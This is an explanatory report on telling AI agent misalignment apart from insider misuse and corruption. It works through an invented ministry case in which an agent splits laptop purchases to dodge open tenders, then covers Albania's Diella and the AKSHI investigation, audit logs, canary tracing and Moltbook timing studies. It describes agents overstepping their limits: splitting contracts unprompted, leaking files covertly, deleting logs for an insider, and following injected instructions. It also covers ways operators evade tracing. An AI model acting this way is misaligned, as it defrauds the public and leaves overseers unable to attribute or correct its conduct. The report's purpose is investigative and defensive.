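# Telling AI Agent Misalignment Apart from Insider Misuse and Corruption in Opaque Institutions

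## What has to be told apart, and why some institutions make it hard

An AI agent is a language model given a goal and tools, such as accounts, code or a browser, that chooses its own steps. A chatbot can explain how a ministry buys office chairs, while an agent can log in, compare the offers and order the chairs. Institutions now trust agents with much more sensitive work. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) report in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that the US Department of War's platform, GenAI.mil, has passed 1.3 million users, and that agents its personnel build there may work on the department's most sensitive unclassified data.

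Insider misuse means using legitimate access, including access to an agent, for a purpose the institution's rules forbid. Corruption is narrower and means that an official, or a network of officials, abuses an entrusted office for private or factional gain. A clerk who reads a neighbour's tax file out of curiosity misuses access but is not corrupt.

An agent can also break the rules when no person has told it to, which is roughly what researchers mean by misalignment. If such an agent works in an office whose officials already rig contracts, a forbidden payment has at least two plausible sources, the agent and the officials, and they may have worked together. If investigators blame the agent for a human fraud, the officials can continue it. Investigators who blame the officials for something the agent did unprompted record an early sign of misalignment as corruption, and other offices keep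 using the same model.

### Misaligned by what standard?

Every AI agent has a developer and an operator. The developer is the organisation that trained the model the agent runs on, and the operator is the institution or person that deploys the agent and sets its instructions and permissions. In a well-run agency, the developer's wishes, the operator's wishes and the law roughly agree, so it hardly matters whose wishes define good behaviour. It matters a great deal in a corrupt agency, where the operator's wishes may conflict with the developer's and with the law.

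Pistillo and colleagues, from the evaluation group Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, define misalignment as a model's goals, and so its behaviour, deviating from what its developers "and/or" deployers intended. Suppose the head of a purchasing office deploys an agent and intends a contract to go to a cousin's firm. If the deployer's intention is the standard, an agent that honestly refuses to help is misaligned and one that complies is not, which can't be right.

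An agent is therefore misaligned, as the term is used here, when it pursues aims or uses means that its developer and the rules of its deployment do not permit, without any person directing it to. Those rules, which include the law that binds the institution, set the standard rather than the wishes of whoever is typing. An official who gives a corrupt order to an obedient agent is therefore misusing it. The developer may well think the model should have refused, and may want to strengthen its safeguards, but the episode is not evidence that the agent has aims of its own. An agent that refuses the order disobeys its user but may be following the law.

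Whistleblowing is a harder case. Pistillo and colleagues list it among the misaligned behaviours that models have shown in research settings, by which they mean a covert attempt to report information without telling the developer or the deployer. Suppose the purchasing agent finds evidence of a bribe and secretly mails the files to a newspaper. Its aim may be lawful, but it has probably broken the terms on which it got access to the files. If so, the act is misaligned even though the bribe was real. An agent that decides for itself when secrecy and unauthorised disclosure are justified has taken a power nobody gave it, and the next time it may judge the facts wrongly. But if the deployment rules require the agent to send suspected bribery to an outside auditor, making the same report to that auditor is part of its job.

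One objection to this definition is that a corrupt ministry can write rules that authorise direct awards to favoured firms, then call any agent that resists "misaligned". The developer's limits and the law still apply, which gives some protection, but that protection depends on somebody being able to read the ministry's rules and compare them with the law.

Official American definitions of insider risk don't depend on motive. Pistillo and colleagues quote one under which an insider can do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", and they conclude that the risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human staff pose. That is enough for someone designing access controls, which should limit the damage whoever the insider is. An investigator also has to find out whether the agent or an official was responsible, because the remedies differ. Dismissing an official doesn't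 fix a misaligned agent, and a corrupt official can find another tool if only the agent is replaced. Pistillo and colleagues also caution that bad behaviour in adversarial tests does not necessarily carry over to deployment, so an investigator can't conclude from such tests that the agent was responsible.

Opacity makes the investigator's job much harder in some institutions. An institution is opaque if nobody independent of the people involved can check its records, decisions and audits. Opacity and corruption can occur separately. For example, an honest intelligence service may be thoroughly opaque. When an institution is both opaque and corrupt, corruption becomes a rival explanation to misalignment for whatever the agent does, and opacity leaves investigators without the records they would need to tell which explanation is right.

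### The agent that splits contracts

This report uses one invented case throughout. A ministry must hold an open tender, which any qualified firm may enter, for every purchase above €50,000. For anything smaller, an official may invite a few firms and choose one. The obvious way around this rule is to split a large purchase into smaller ones. Spahiu (2026) notes in the *Balkan Journal of Interdisciplinary Research* that European procurement standards aim to prevent the artificial splitting of tenders to favour particular bidders.

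The ministry gives an agent the job of routine buying. The agent can read the office's old purchasing files, write to suppliers and place orders from its own account. Its instructions are to shorten the time between a request and a delivery. Some months later an auditor notices that a €192,000 purchase of laptops went out as four orders of €48,000. Purchases of furniture and then cleaning services were also divided into smaller orders, and none of these purchases went to open tender.

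The auditor has at least eight explanations to choose from.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What kind of cause it is |
|---|---|---|
| An official ordered the splits | An instruction in the agent's messages or settings, or a change in its behaviour soon after a spoken order led someone to alter them. The splits follow that official's projects and contacts. | Insider misuse |
| An official used the agent's credentials | Orders under the agent's account with no model activity behind them: no prompt, and none of the text a model writes while it works. | Insider misuse |
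| The agent chose to split in order to meet a target | Splits wherever an open tender would have missed the delivery target, whichever firm wins. No instruction to split. The splits fade if the operator drops the target. | Misalignment |
| The agent copied the office's past files | New splits that resemble old ones in size, timing and supplier. Purchases with no precedent in the files go to open tender. | Misalignment, learnt from human conduct |
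| An outsider manipulated the agent's inputs | Planted text or false data in an offer, e-mail or web page that the agent read. The splits begin after the agent reads it and favour whoever planted it. | Attack from outside |
| Someone built in a hidden preference | The same firm or group gains under different officials, targets and files. Nobody finds an instruction in the office, and other offices with the same system show the same tilt. | Misuse by a builder or supplier |
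| The agent made a plain error | Splits that go back to one misreading, such as taking €50,000 for the largest order the ministry allows. They favour nobody, and they stop once someone corrects the misreading. | Neither misuse nor misalignment |
| A person and the agent both contributed | A partial instruction, with splits that go beyond it to other departments, other suppliers or later dates. | Both |

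The table gives only the traces that each explanation should leave. How likely each explanation is also depends partly on how often officials in such offices split contracts anyway. Several of the traces overlap badly. An official's order, copied files, an outsider's interference or a hidden preference would each lead to one firm winning repeatedly, which is the finding that would interest most auditors. Repeated wins count against the delivery target, since an agent pursuing only speed has no reason to prefer one firm, though the favoured firm might just be the fastest. Knowing who gained from the splits therefore rules out fewer explanations than one would hope.

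The row about copied files is the hardest to classify. The conduct fits the definition of misalignment, because no person directed the agent and the means are forbidden, but the agent learnt it from years of human rule-breaking. Although the officials can truthfully say that they never told it to split anything, one could reasonably hold them responsible, because they gave it a rigged archive and asked it to work like the office. If an investigator reports only who was responsible and not what caused the conduct, the developer will not learn that the model picks up fraud from examples.

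A hidden preference is hard to trace because someone directed the agent earlier and elsewhere, while training the model, writing its standing instructions or choosing which suppliers it could see. An auditor who interviews everyone in the ministry and reads every message might find nothing, and could wrongly conclude that the agent developed the preference by itself.

Plain error deserves more attention than it usually gets. An agent that has misread a legal threshold as a cap on order size will place orders just under it without intending to evade the rule, producing the same figures as someone who does intend to. The difference would show in how the agent treats tenders, since an agent that has made this mistake has no reason to avoid them and might run an open tender for each €48,000 lot.

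When a case mixes insider misuse with misalignment, any single verdict will be false. Suppose an official writes, "These laptops can't get stuck in a tender." The agent splits the laptop purchase into smaller orders to avoid a tender, as the official surely wanted. It then does the same for furniture and cleaning, which the official never mentioned and might not want split. Splitting the laptop purchase is insider misuse, but splitting the other two looks like misalignment, or perhaps like an agent that mistook one hint for a standing policy. The auditor therefore has to judge each purchase separately.

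### Who acted, and why

Actor attribution means finding out who or what carried out an act. Causal explanation means finding out why, which can remain unknown long after the actor is identified.

Suppose the auditor establishes beyond doubt that the agent itself placed all four laptop orders. This rules out only one of the table's eight rows, the one in which an official borrowed the agent's credentials. The agent could still, for example, have been following an instruction, pursuing a target, imitating old files, tricked by a supplier or misreading a number. The headline "AI agent broke procurement law" would be true in all seven remaining rows, so it would support no conclusion about misalignment.

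The auditor may also learn why the orders were split before learning who placed them. An e-mail in which an official celebrates the result, for example, would be strong evidence that the splits served to keep a particular competitor out. But the auditor still wouldn't know whether the official placed the orders under the agent's account or had the agent place them. The first case calls for better control of passwords, and the second for a model that refuses such instructions, which researchers can test directly by giving agents corrupt instructions.

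### Hidden, mistaken or blamed

Human wrongdoing can interfere with the discovery of an agent's misconduct in three ways, and they need different remedies.

Officials' existing misconduct can hide an agent's. If the ministry's officials split thirty contracts a year before the agent came, another six split by the agent attract no attention, so nobody investigates their cause. The only way to catch them is to examine orders that seem normal for that office.

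Investigators can mistakenly attribute the agent's conduct to the officials. Here the auditor does notice the laptop orders, remembers that the deputy head was caught splitting contracts two years ago, and concludes that the deputy head is splitting them again. Nobody lied, but the auditor misread the evidence, so better reasoning about the evidence already in hand would help.

Someone with something to gain can also shift the blame. The firm that sold the ministry its agent would much rather the auditor suspected the deputy head than the agent, and may confidently accuse the deputy head. The auditor then has to ask what the accuser stands to lose, as well as what happened.

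All three can also happen in reverse. A known fault in the agent can provide cover for an official's fraud, an auditor who has just taken a course on AI risk may see misalignment where there was only a bribe, and an official who ordered the splits can blame the agent. The Lowy Institute's *Albania's AI-generated minister* records a worry of this kind in the Western Balkans, where one observer joked, "When unpopular decisions come, blame the bot."

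One failure can also lead to another. A year of hidden splits makes the office's statistics look worse than its officials' own conduct justifies. The next auditor is then more likely to suspect the officials, which makes the vendor's story easier to believe.

### Albania's AI minister and the agency that built it

The bot in that joke was Diella, and Albania is the nearest thing to a public example of this setting, though not of a misaligned agent. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's portal for public services and documents. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama promoted it to the cabinet and gave it responsibility for public procurement. El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reports that the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed and manages the system with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI,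 which makes AKSHI the operator. The developer of the underlying model is probably OpenAI, although the EU's Institute for Security Studies (EUISS, 2025) noted that no official document confirmed it.

Three months after the promotion, AKSHI's leadership came under investigation for rigging tenders. On 16 December 2025, SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office against corruption and organised crime, announced measures against eight people (Tirana Times, *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe*, 2025). They included the agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and its deputy director, who were both placed under house arrest.

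SPAK alleges that senior officials helped a criminal group around two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiri, control the agency's purchasing. According to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026), investigators have examined 19 procedures with a combined ceiling of about 5.9 billion lek, or €59 million. They say the group fixed winners in advance, inflated the value of tenders and steered millions of euros to its own companies. They also allege violence. A technology entrepreneur says that men with a police siren on their vehicle seized him in August 2025, hooded him and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his complaints against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. 24 Ore's *OCCRP*, an Albanian account of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, adds that the kidnappers released him once he agreed.

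These are accusations. NOA's *DOSJA AKSHI* (2025) reported that the special court found reasonable suspicion, which is enough to justify detention but falls far short of a finding of guilt. By mid-August 2026 prosecutors had charged several people and indicted nobody, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Police arrested Agasi on 26 August, and his lawyer told reporters that Agasi denies any legal responsibility (Gazeta Shqip, *E vizitoi në qeli, flet avokati i Ergys Agasit*). Two days later the court kept him in jail, and his lawyer said the hostage-taking accusation had been dropped and another added (PortaliFiks, *GJKKO e la në burg, flet avokati i Ergys Agasit*, 2026).

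The courts have not given the prosecutors everything they wanted. An appeals court overturned part of an asset seizure worth more than €40 million. After Karçanaj's lawyers appealed, the Supreme Court replaced her house arrest with a duty to report to the judicial police twice a month. According to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*, she was complying in early November 2026, her passport had been confiscated, and the investigation was still open. On 4 December, a judge ruled on a side matter, ordering the release of Agasi's cousin, whom prosecutors accuse of removing expensive wines from the businessman's cellar, according to Albeu's *Special Court of Appeal revokes Enio Agasi's detention order* (2026).

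A year after Diella's promotion, El País reported no sign that anyone had used it for irregularities, and IntelliNews noted that its development was not among the suspect tenders. The absence of signs would normally be weak evidence in an agency with secret tenders, but it is more credible here because Diella has had almost nothing to do with tenders. The head of Albania's Public Procurement Agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still "in development" and that officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications. In November 2026 the government had the avatar deliver a video message, which 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reproduced. According to the script, version 4.0 handles about 20,000 interactions a day on e-Albania, where it does the modest work of opening services for citizens and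 helping them through the steps to a finished document. In the script, procurement is still a future task, and the government has promised that human officials will always take the final decision.

AKSHI is a useful example because it has been so hard to see into. Some of its tenders counted as state secrets. In *Emirton Suli's testimony in SPAK*, published by Vox News, a witness told prosecutors that the secret procedures were easier to manipulate because nobody published them. He said the working groups always got the names of the firms to invite from one man, and that in 99% of cases the firms' replies arrived together in one envelope, as if a single bidder had written them all. The man he named reportedly told prosecutors that he made his appointments on the director's orders. Even when no AI agent is involved, then, investigators can have a fair idea of who did something and still face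 a dispute about why.

Outside checks may have failed as well. SPAK suspects a deputy director of the Tirana police of having protected the group. It also accuses the former head of the State Intelligence Service of passing state information to Agasi, who was then on the run, according to Albeu's *Helped Ergys Agasi with secret information*. If SPAK is right, some of the people responsible for investigating AKSHI from outside were not independent of the people inside it.

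SPAK got in anyway, which shows that opacity comes in degrees. According to NOA, a key part of the evidence is video and audio from a hidden device in Agasi's office, including the remark that a project "makes 2 million, we'll make it 4". Prosecutors take this as proof that the group inflated prices on purpose. A hidden microphone works because people who rig a tender have to talk to each other. An agent that split contracts to meet a delivery target would have no such conversation to record, so investigators would have to rely on the agency's own files.

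Critics of Diella raised that difficulty before the arrests. EUISS warned that the system would make countless "micro-decisions" in sorting and framing information, beyond direct political oversight, and asked how anyone would trace them. It also said attackers could get into the system with stolen credentials or by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text the model reads; these match, or nearly match, two of the less familiar causes in the table. An opinion piece in Kosovo 2.0 argued that as long as the source code, algorithms and training data stay closed, "algorithmic corruption" could replace the human kind and be much harder to detect. *AI and Human Rights* (2025), by the Albanian Helsinki Committee and SCIDEV, found that the government had introduced Diella without a clear legal basis or a comprehensive assessment of the risks to human rights. Nobody has settled who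 would answer for Diella's decisions, and the opposition Democratic Party has taken that question to the Constitutional Court.

People confused the machine with its makers even before the machine had acted. In early December 2025, a Croatian satirical outlet joked that police had arrested Albania's AI minister for taking a bribe of 14 bitcoins. Karaj (2026), in *How "Diella" Was Used by the Russian Pravda Network to Spread Disinformation*, traces what followed. On 5 December, the Pravda network, an automated propaganda operation, ran the joke as news in several languages. The speaker of the Russian parliament then repeated it to Vladimir Putin as proof of the dangers of AI. Eleven days after Pravda's articles, SPAK announced the real case against the officials. Pravda later reused a *New York Times* report about those officials, and the real scandal made the false story more believable.

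If Diella had been evaluating bids in 2025, the joke would have been much harder to dismiss. Every explanation in the table would have been possible, from an official's order to a preference that somebody had built in. Prosecutors would have needed the system's instructions, its account records and the times of its actions to choose among them, and AKSHI would have held all three.

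## Establishing who acted: credentials, logs and timing

The ministry's purchasing system lists the four laptop orders under the agent's account, but how much that proves depends on how the entries got there.

### From a request to a line in the log

Suppose a clerk types a request for 160 laptops. The software around the model, called scaffolding, combines the request with the agent's standing instructions and any files it needs, then sends the combined text to the model. The model usually runs on the servers of an outside company, the host, which records the text, the reply, the time and the customer's account. The reply includes an order for 40 laptops, written in a fixed format. The scaffolding turns this into a command to the purchasing system and attaches a credential, such as a password or a secret key. The purchasing system checks that the credential is valid and that the account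 may place orders, then places the order and logs the time, the account and the amount.

The purchasing system receives only a credential and a command, and neither shows whether a model was involved. An official with a copy of the agent's key could send the same command by hand, and the log entry would be the same. Some logs also record the network address a command came from, which would expose an official who did this from home but not one who first logged on to the agent's server.

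Two common shortcuts make this worse. One is sharing a service account, which is an account created for software rather than a person. If the ministry's agent, its invoicing program and two administrators all use the same account, every line in the log has four possible sources. The other is letting the agent use a clerk's login, which needs no setup. The agent's orders then carry the clerk's name, so investigators may suspect an innocent clerk or believe a guilty one who blames the agent.

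Security agencies have begun to warn about this. At the start of May, CISA (2026), the American cyber defence agency, released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) jointly with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance describes a scenario close to the ministry's, in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, e-mail and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's access, and then changes contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because everything happens under a trusted identity.

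Security engineers call this pattern a "confused deputy", where someone with few powers gets a program with many powers to act for them. The attacker in the scenario is an outsider, but a clerk with no power to approve contracts is in much the same position if they can message an agent that has it. Software that looks for unusual behaviour may not catch this, since the agencies warn that an intruder with a trusted identity can pass as normal.

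### What better records would add

In their joint guidance, the agencies ask developers to give each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys. The agent signs each command with a private key, and the purchasing system checks the signature with a matching public key, so the private key never leaves the agent's side. The invoicing program and the administrators would need separate keys. A register would list every approved agent, and the system would refuse any key that wasn't on it. The agencies also want credentials to expire when a job ends, so that a copied key would stop working then.

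A valid signature still proves only that someone or something used the key. An administrator with access to the key on the server can sign an order by hand. The guidance partly addresses this with attestation, which requires the agent to prove that it is running the expected, unmodified code. An official's home-made script should fail that check. But if the ministry's head of IT both writes and approves the expected code, a version that places orders on request could pass.

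Delegation needs a record too. The guidance would bar agents from handing on authority without an expiry time and a "recorded grant chain", which shows who gave whom permission to do what. Suppose the head of purchasing authorises the agent to buy laptops for up to €200,000 by the end of June, and that agent authorises a second one to write to suppliers. Each step would be recorded, so the auditor could trace the laptop orders back to the head of purchasing, and might find no record that anyone authorised the furniture orders.

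This would help a lot with the mixed case, in which an official hints at splitting one purchase and the agent splits three. It would help less if the grant were worded as "routine purchasing, until further notice", as many probably would be. A grant also shows only that the agent was allowed to buy laptops, not that anyone told it to split the order, and a spoken hint would leave no entry.

These records are little use as evidence if a suspect can edit them. The agencies recommend running agents in environments where they can't write to the logs. In another of their scenarios, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to do both, and it destroys evidence by carrying out the request. Any surviving record of the deletion points to the agent rather than the insider.

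The guidance would require a human to approve every request to delete a log. That is sensible in an honest office, but in the ministry the approver might be the deputy head who splits contracts. The log therefore has to be stored where neither the agent nor any official can change it, or at least not without being noticed.

A hash chain is one established way to do this. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of text, and changing one character of the text produces a different fingerprint. Each entry in the log contains the hash of the entry before it, so to hide a change to the second laptop order, someone would have to recalculate every later hash. If the ministry sends its newest hash to an independent body every night, the recalculated chain won't match the hashes that body already holds. The method exposes later tampering, but not entries that were false when written or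 orders that bypassed the system.

With separate keys and a protected log, the auditor could test whether an official used the agent's credentials. If an order was signed with the agent's key but the host has no record of a model producing it, a person or another program probably used the key. If the host recorded the model requesting that exact order, the agent placed it, although an official may have told it to.

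The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Spending public money in an office with a history of rigged contracts is hard to describe as either.

### The records to ask for

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the records an investigator would need after an agent causes harm and groups them into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. The most useful records for investigating the laptop orders are listed below.

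| Record | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions and users' messages | Whether anyone told the agent in writing to split the purchase |
| Offers, e-mails and web pages the agent read | Whether a supplier planted an instruction or false data |
| The model's replies, actions and reasoning trace | Whether the model produced four orders |
| Logs of each part of the scaffolding | Whether ordinary software cut one €192,000 order into four |
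| Times, session numbers and user identifiers | Whose session led to the orders, and whether the model was running at the time |
| Model version, settings and a log of changes | Whether the splits began after an update |
| How the agent got access to the purchasing system | Whose credential it used, and who else had it |
| State of the purchasing system before, during and after | Whether someone had already prepared four orders when the agent opened it |

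The scaffolding logs are easy to forget. If a programmer once set the ordering software to split large orders, perhaps to get around a payment card limit, this could happen without the model or any current official deciding to do it.

An inquiry can stall without the less public items on the list. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious e-mail with hidden instructions extract confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public notices describe what could happen. Outsiders still can't establish why the model followed the instructions, because they lack the detailed logs, reasoning traces and documentation of Copilot's defences.

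Time is a bigger problem for the ministry's auditor, who noticed the orders months later. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. A government office may have good reasons to want such an agreement, but a corrupt office would also benefit from the missing records. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, for instance where an agent can make purchases from a user's account, as the ministry's agent can.

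The proposal relies on developers and operators to keep the records and hand them over, which is mostly voluntary at present. In an opaque ministry, the operator may be a suspect. An auditor should therefore ask the ministry and the host separately for their records of the same event, since an official who edits the ministry's copy probably can't edit the host's.

### Tracing an agent from outside

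Some investigators start without access to any of this evidence. A supplier might receive odd e-mails from a purchasing office and be unable to tell whether an agent wrote them, or whose agent it was. The supplier has the e-mails and the model's host has its inputs and outputs, but neither can match the two. The same gap appeared in the 2026 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face, which saw the attack while OpenAI separately found that its own agent was behaving strangely.

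*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes connecting the two with a canary, a distinctive signal that investigators place in something the agent will read.

1. An authorised body, such as the police, plants the canary. In an offer to the purchasing office, it could be a reference code such as RMA-7T4Q19.
2. The investigators note when the agent read the offer, then send the code and a narrow window of time to each host.
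3. Each host searches the sessions that were active in that window. The investigators never see other customers' text.
4. A host that finds a match returns a ranked list of sessions and accounts, or warns or suspends the customer itself.

The code works well against an operator who isn't hiding. In the experiments, the search found every code that reached the model from a conversation or from a server the agent was attacking. Some ordinary web-reading software dropped part of the marked text before it reached the model, so investigators have to place the code where the agent's software will keep it.

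An operator who is hiding can destroy the code by having a program rewrite incoming text before the model reads it. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues instead use properties of meaning or style, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a web page. The investigators secretly choose several from a longer list, and the host looks for sessions that contain enough of them. In one test on conversations, the researchers planted five properties and counted any three as a match. They found 96.4% of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of the unmarked ones. The detection rate fell to 83.1% after simple rephrasing, and to 19.2% when an operator knew the full list and rewrote every property on it.

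Planting nine properties made the method more robust. It still found 84.7% of conversations after the targeted rewriting, which also removed 27% of the numbers in the messages. A purchasing agent that loses about a quarter of the prices and quantities it reads won't be much use to someone committing fraud.

If 10,000 sessions were active in the window, an error rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 false matches. A stricter test that required six of nine properties would produce about 20, but it would miss roughly a fifth of the marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the result as a list for people to review, and an investigator shouldn't accuse anyone on the basis of that list.

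The protocol assumes that a host runs the model, keeps records, and will search them honestly without alerting the operator. It also assumes that investigators can put their text where the agent will read it. This is easy if the agent answers e-mail, but if it only visits sites of its own choosing, investigators have to guess where it will go next.

It fails entirely if a state downloads a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and runs the model on its own machines, because no outside host then has records to search. Chocron and colleagues exclude this case, arguing that operators of capable agents generally prefer hosted models because these are convenient and powerful. That may hold for sophisticated hacking, but splitting a laptop order doesn't require the best model available, and a secretive ministry can cite data protection as a reason to keep everything in its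 own building.

Even a correct match identifies only an account or a session. Suppose investigators send a code only to the deputy head's mailbox, and it appears under the ministry's account with the host. A model has read the deputy head's mail, but it may have answered the mail unprompted, or the deputy head may have pasted the text into a chatbot and asked for a summary. If the code appeared under the favoured supplier's account instead, the auditor would have a much better lead but still wouldn't know how the code got there.

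Chocron and colleagues allow any sufficiently long piece of the agent's input to serve as a code if it is unique within the window. This gives an auditor who arrives after the event another option. In principle, a host that still had the records could search them for a sentence from a real offer that the agent read in the spring.

### Regular and irregular timing

The times of an account's actions may be public even when nobody can see its prompts. The best-known attempt to use such timing concerns Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Its agents seemed to found a religion, claim consciousness and declare hostility to humanity. If the agents posted unprompted, the hostile posts at least merited attention as possible signs of misalignment, but if their owners had told them what to do, the posts were better evidence about the owners than about the agents.

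Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to use the timing of posts to separate autonomous agent activity from human influence. Many Moltbook agents ran on OpenClaw, software that woke them on a schedule, which Li describes as every four hours or more. An agent left to itself should therefore post at fairly even intervals, while an owner who steps in will make the intervals less even. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean, and read a value under 0.5 as autonomous and a value over 1.0 as human-influenced.

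Three invented accounts show how it works.

| Gaps between posts | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1 and 3.8 hours | 4 hours | 0.14 hours | 0.04 | Autonomous |
| 0.5, 0.5, 1, 2 and 16 hours | 4 hours | 6.0 hours | 1.5 | Human-influenced |
| 1, 1 and 238 minutes, over and over | 80 minutes | 112 minutes | 1.4 | Human-influenced |

The first two accounts have the same average gap but very different scores, as Li intended. The account in the bottom row could belong to a program that runs every four hours and sends three posts, one minute apart. The method classifies this account as human-influenced, which would be wrong if the program ran without any human involvement. The opposite error is just as easy to produce, since a person who posts by hand at nine every morning, including weekends, would score close to zero.

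Li collected 226,938 posts from 55,932 accounts over fourteen days. Only 9,838 accounts had posted at least five times, as the method requires. Li classified 15.3% of those accounts as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between. None of six widely shared themes began with an account that clearly posted at regular intervals, and Li concluded that the famous posts were probably human performances.

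Li had no set of accounts whose real operators were known, so the method had to be checked in other ways. Neither the posts' content nor the owners' profiles were significantly related to the timing. The main check came from a security breach that forced Moltbook offline, for 44 hours according to Li. The restart cancelled every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that people were actively behind the irregular accounts.

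It is weaker confirmation than it looks. Every agent needed a person to reconnect it, so a quick return may show only that the owner was paying attention. The paper is also inconsistent about the order of return. One passage says the human-run accounts came back first, and another says the scheduled agents resumed before people did. Li's start and end times for the shutdown are about 68 hours apart, which doesn't match the 44-hour figure.

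The shutdown may also have created the irregularity that it seemed to confirm. Li describes discarding gaps of less than a second, but doesn't mention discarding the long gap that the shutdown left in the record of every account that posted both before and after it. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for the fourteen days, except for one 44-hour gap, would have a coefficient of 1.02, and a 68-hour gap would raise it to 1.56. Either figure would put the agent among the human-influenced accounts. Unless Li removed that gap, accounts that were active before the shutdown and resumed posting right after it would tend to look irregular, no matter who ran them.

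A later study, *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), more directly undermines the inference that irregular timing indicates a human. It followed Moltbook for 40 days and examined the 100 most active agents that were still running near the end. Of these, 99 were irregular. The typical gap between actions was under four minutes, and about a quarter of all gaps were under one second. The busiest agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no person could do by hand. Zerhoudi and colleagues read the irregularity as a sign of automation, with programs working in rapid bursts and then going idle.

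The two studies measure slightly different things. Li counted only posts, because agents write comments in response to others and at unpredictable times. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted posts and comments together, called any coefficient of 0.7 or more irregular, and chose unusually busy accounts. They also describe a default schedule of 30 minutes instead of four hours. Given these differences, their result doesn't show that Li's 54.8% is wrong, but it does show that a machine can produce a high coefficient, so a high coefficient doesn't prove that a person was acting.

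Probability theory gives another reason to distrust the upper cut-off. When events arrive at random but at a steady average rate, the standard deviation of the gaps equals their mean, so the coefficient is exactly 1. An agent that handled requests as they came in would therefore score about 1 even with nobody steering it. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared the busiest Moltbook agents with this random pattern and found that the agents' activity was burstier. The ministry's agent buys things when departments ask for them, so its coefficient would mostly reflect the timing of their requests.

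The first hostile post on Moltbook came from an account with a coefficient of 0.88, in Li's ambiguous middle range. Li attributed the hostile theme to people mainly because its share of posts fell about sevenfold after the restart. But 75% of the accounts that Li had initially classed as autonomous also stopped posting, so a theme that agents had started themselves might have faded too. People were very probably behind much of what happened on Moltbook, since a security flaw had let anyone post as any agent. But the timing doesn't establish that a person was behind any particular post, and an investigator who relied on it could dismiss a real warning sign as a prank.

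Timing is more useful when the auditor knows the schedule from another source. Suppose the settings show that the ministry's agent can place orders only during a run at two each morning. An order placed under its account at 11.17 then needs another explanation, such as a person who started an extra run or used the key. This reasoning requires settings and a clock that the auditor can trust. The auditor also has to exclude periods when the system was down and separate scheduled actions from replies. It would be wise to test the method on past orders from the same office whose origin is certain, because if it sorts those incorrectly, the auditor has no reason to trust its result for the laptops.

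Speed supports a narrower conclusion. Four orders within one second rule out an official filling in the forms by hand, but an official could still have run a script or instructed the agent.

Timing across accounts can point to a common controller. Li found that four Moltbook accounts wrote about 32% of all comments in the early part of the study. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Someone was probably using software to run them together, although their comments were more varied than usual, which is weak evidence against a single operator. If four ministry departments with separate logins ordered laptops within seconds of one another, the auditor would have similar grounds to look for one source.

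The order of events is often more informative than their regularity. If every split purchase follows within a minute of a message from the deputy head, and purchases without such a message go to open tender, the messages probably contribute to the splitting. The auditor still needs to know what the messages contained, since an agent would also act promptly on an innocent request for laptops.

### When the logs are missing or a suspect kept them

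Investigators can also use evidence other than agent logs. Chocron and colleagues note that investigators can already solve individual cases by combining platform records, infrastructure logs, financial trails and legal powers, though each case takes a separate, slow inquiry. The ministry's suppliers have their own copies of its invitations and orders, and banks have records of the payments. The company hosting the model may have the model's inputs and outputs, and its invoices may survive after that text is gone.

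The auditor could prove from the suppliers and banks alone that four orders went out, when they went and who received the money. The host could say whether the ministry's account was active at the time. If the account was inactive all day, and the ministry had no other account or model of its own, the agent almost certainly didn't place the orders. Activity would be much weaker evidence that the agent did place them, because it might have been working on something else. An invoice for a month's use can't show whether the agent placed the orders.

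The auditor should also find out why a log is missing before drawing conclusions from its absence. If it expired on schedule, the auditor should check whether somebody recently shortened the schedule. If an account deleted it, the auditor again has to establish who was using that account. Even if the deletion is recorded under the agent's name, an official may have been responsible, as with the laptop orders.

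If a suspect kept the log, the auditor can compare a random sample of entries with the suppliers' and banks' copies. The auditor should also trace payments back to the log, because a sample of entries can't reveal one that somebody removed. Agreement supports only the details that outsiders also recorded, such as dates, amounts and recipients. A careful forger would leave those alone and change the prompt. The auditor can't check the part of the log that shows who told the agent what unless the host or another outsider has a copy of it.

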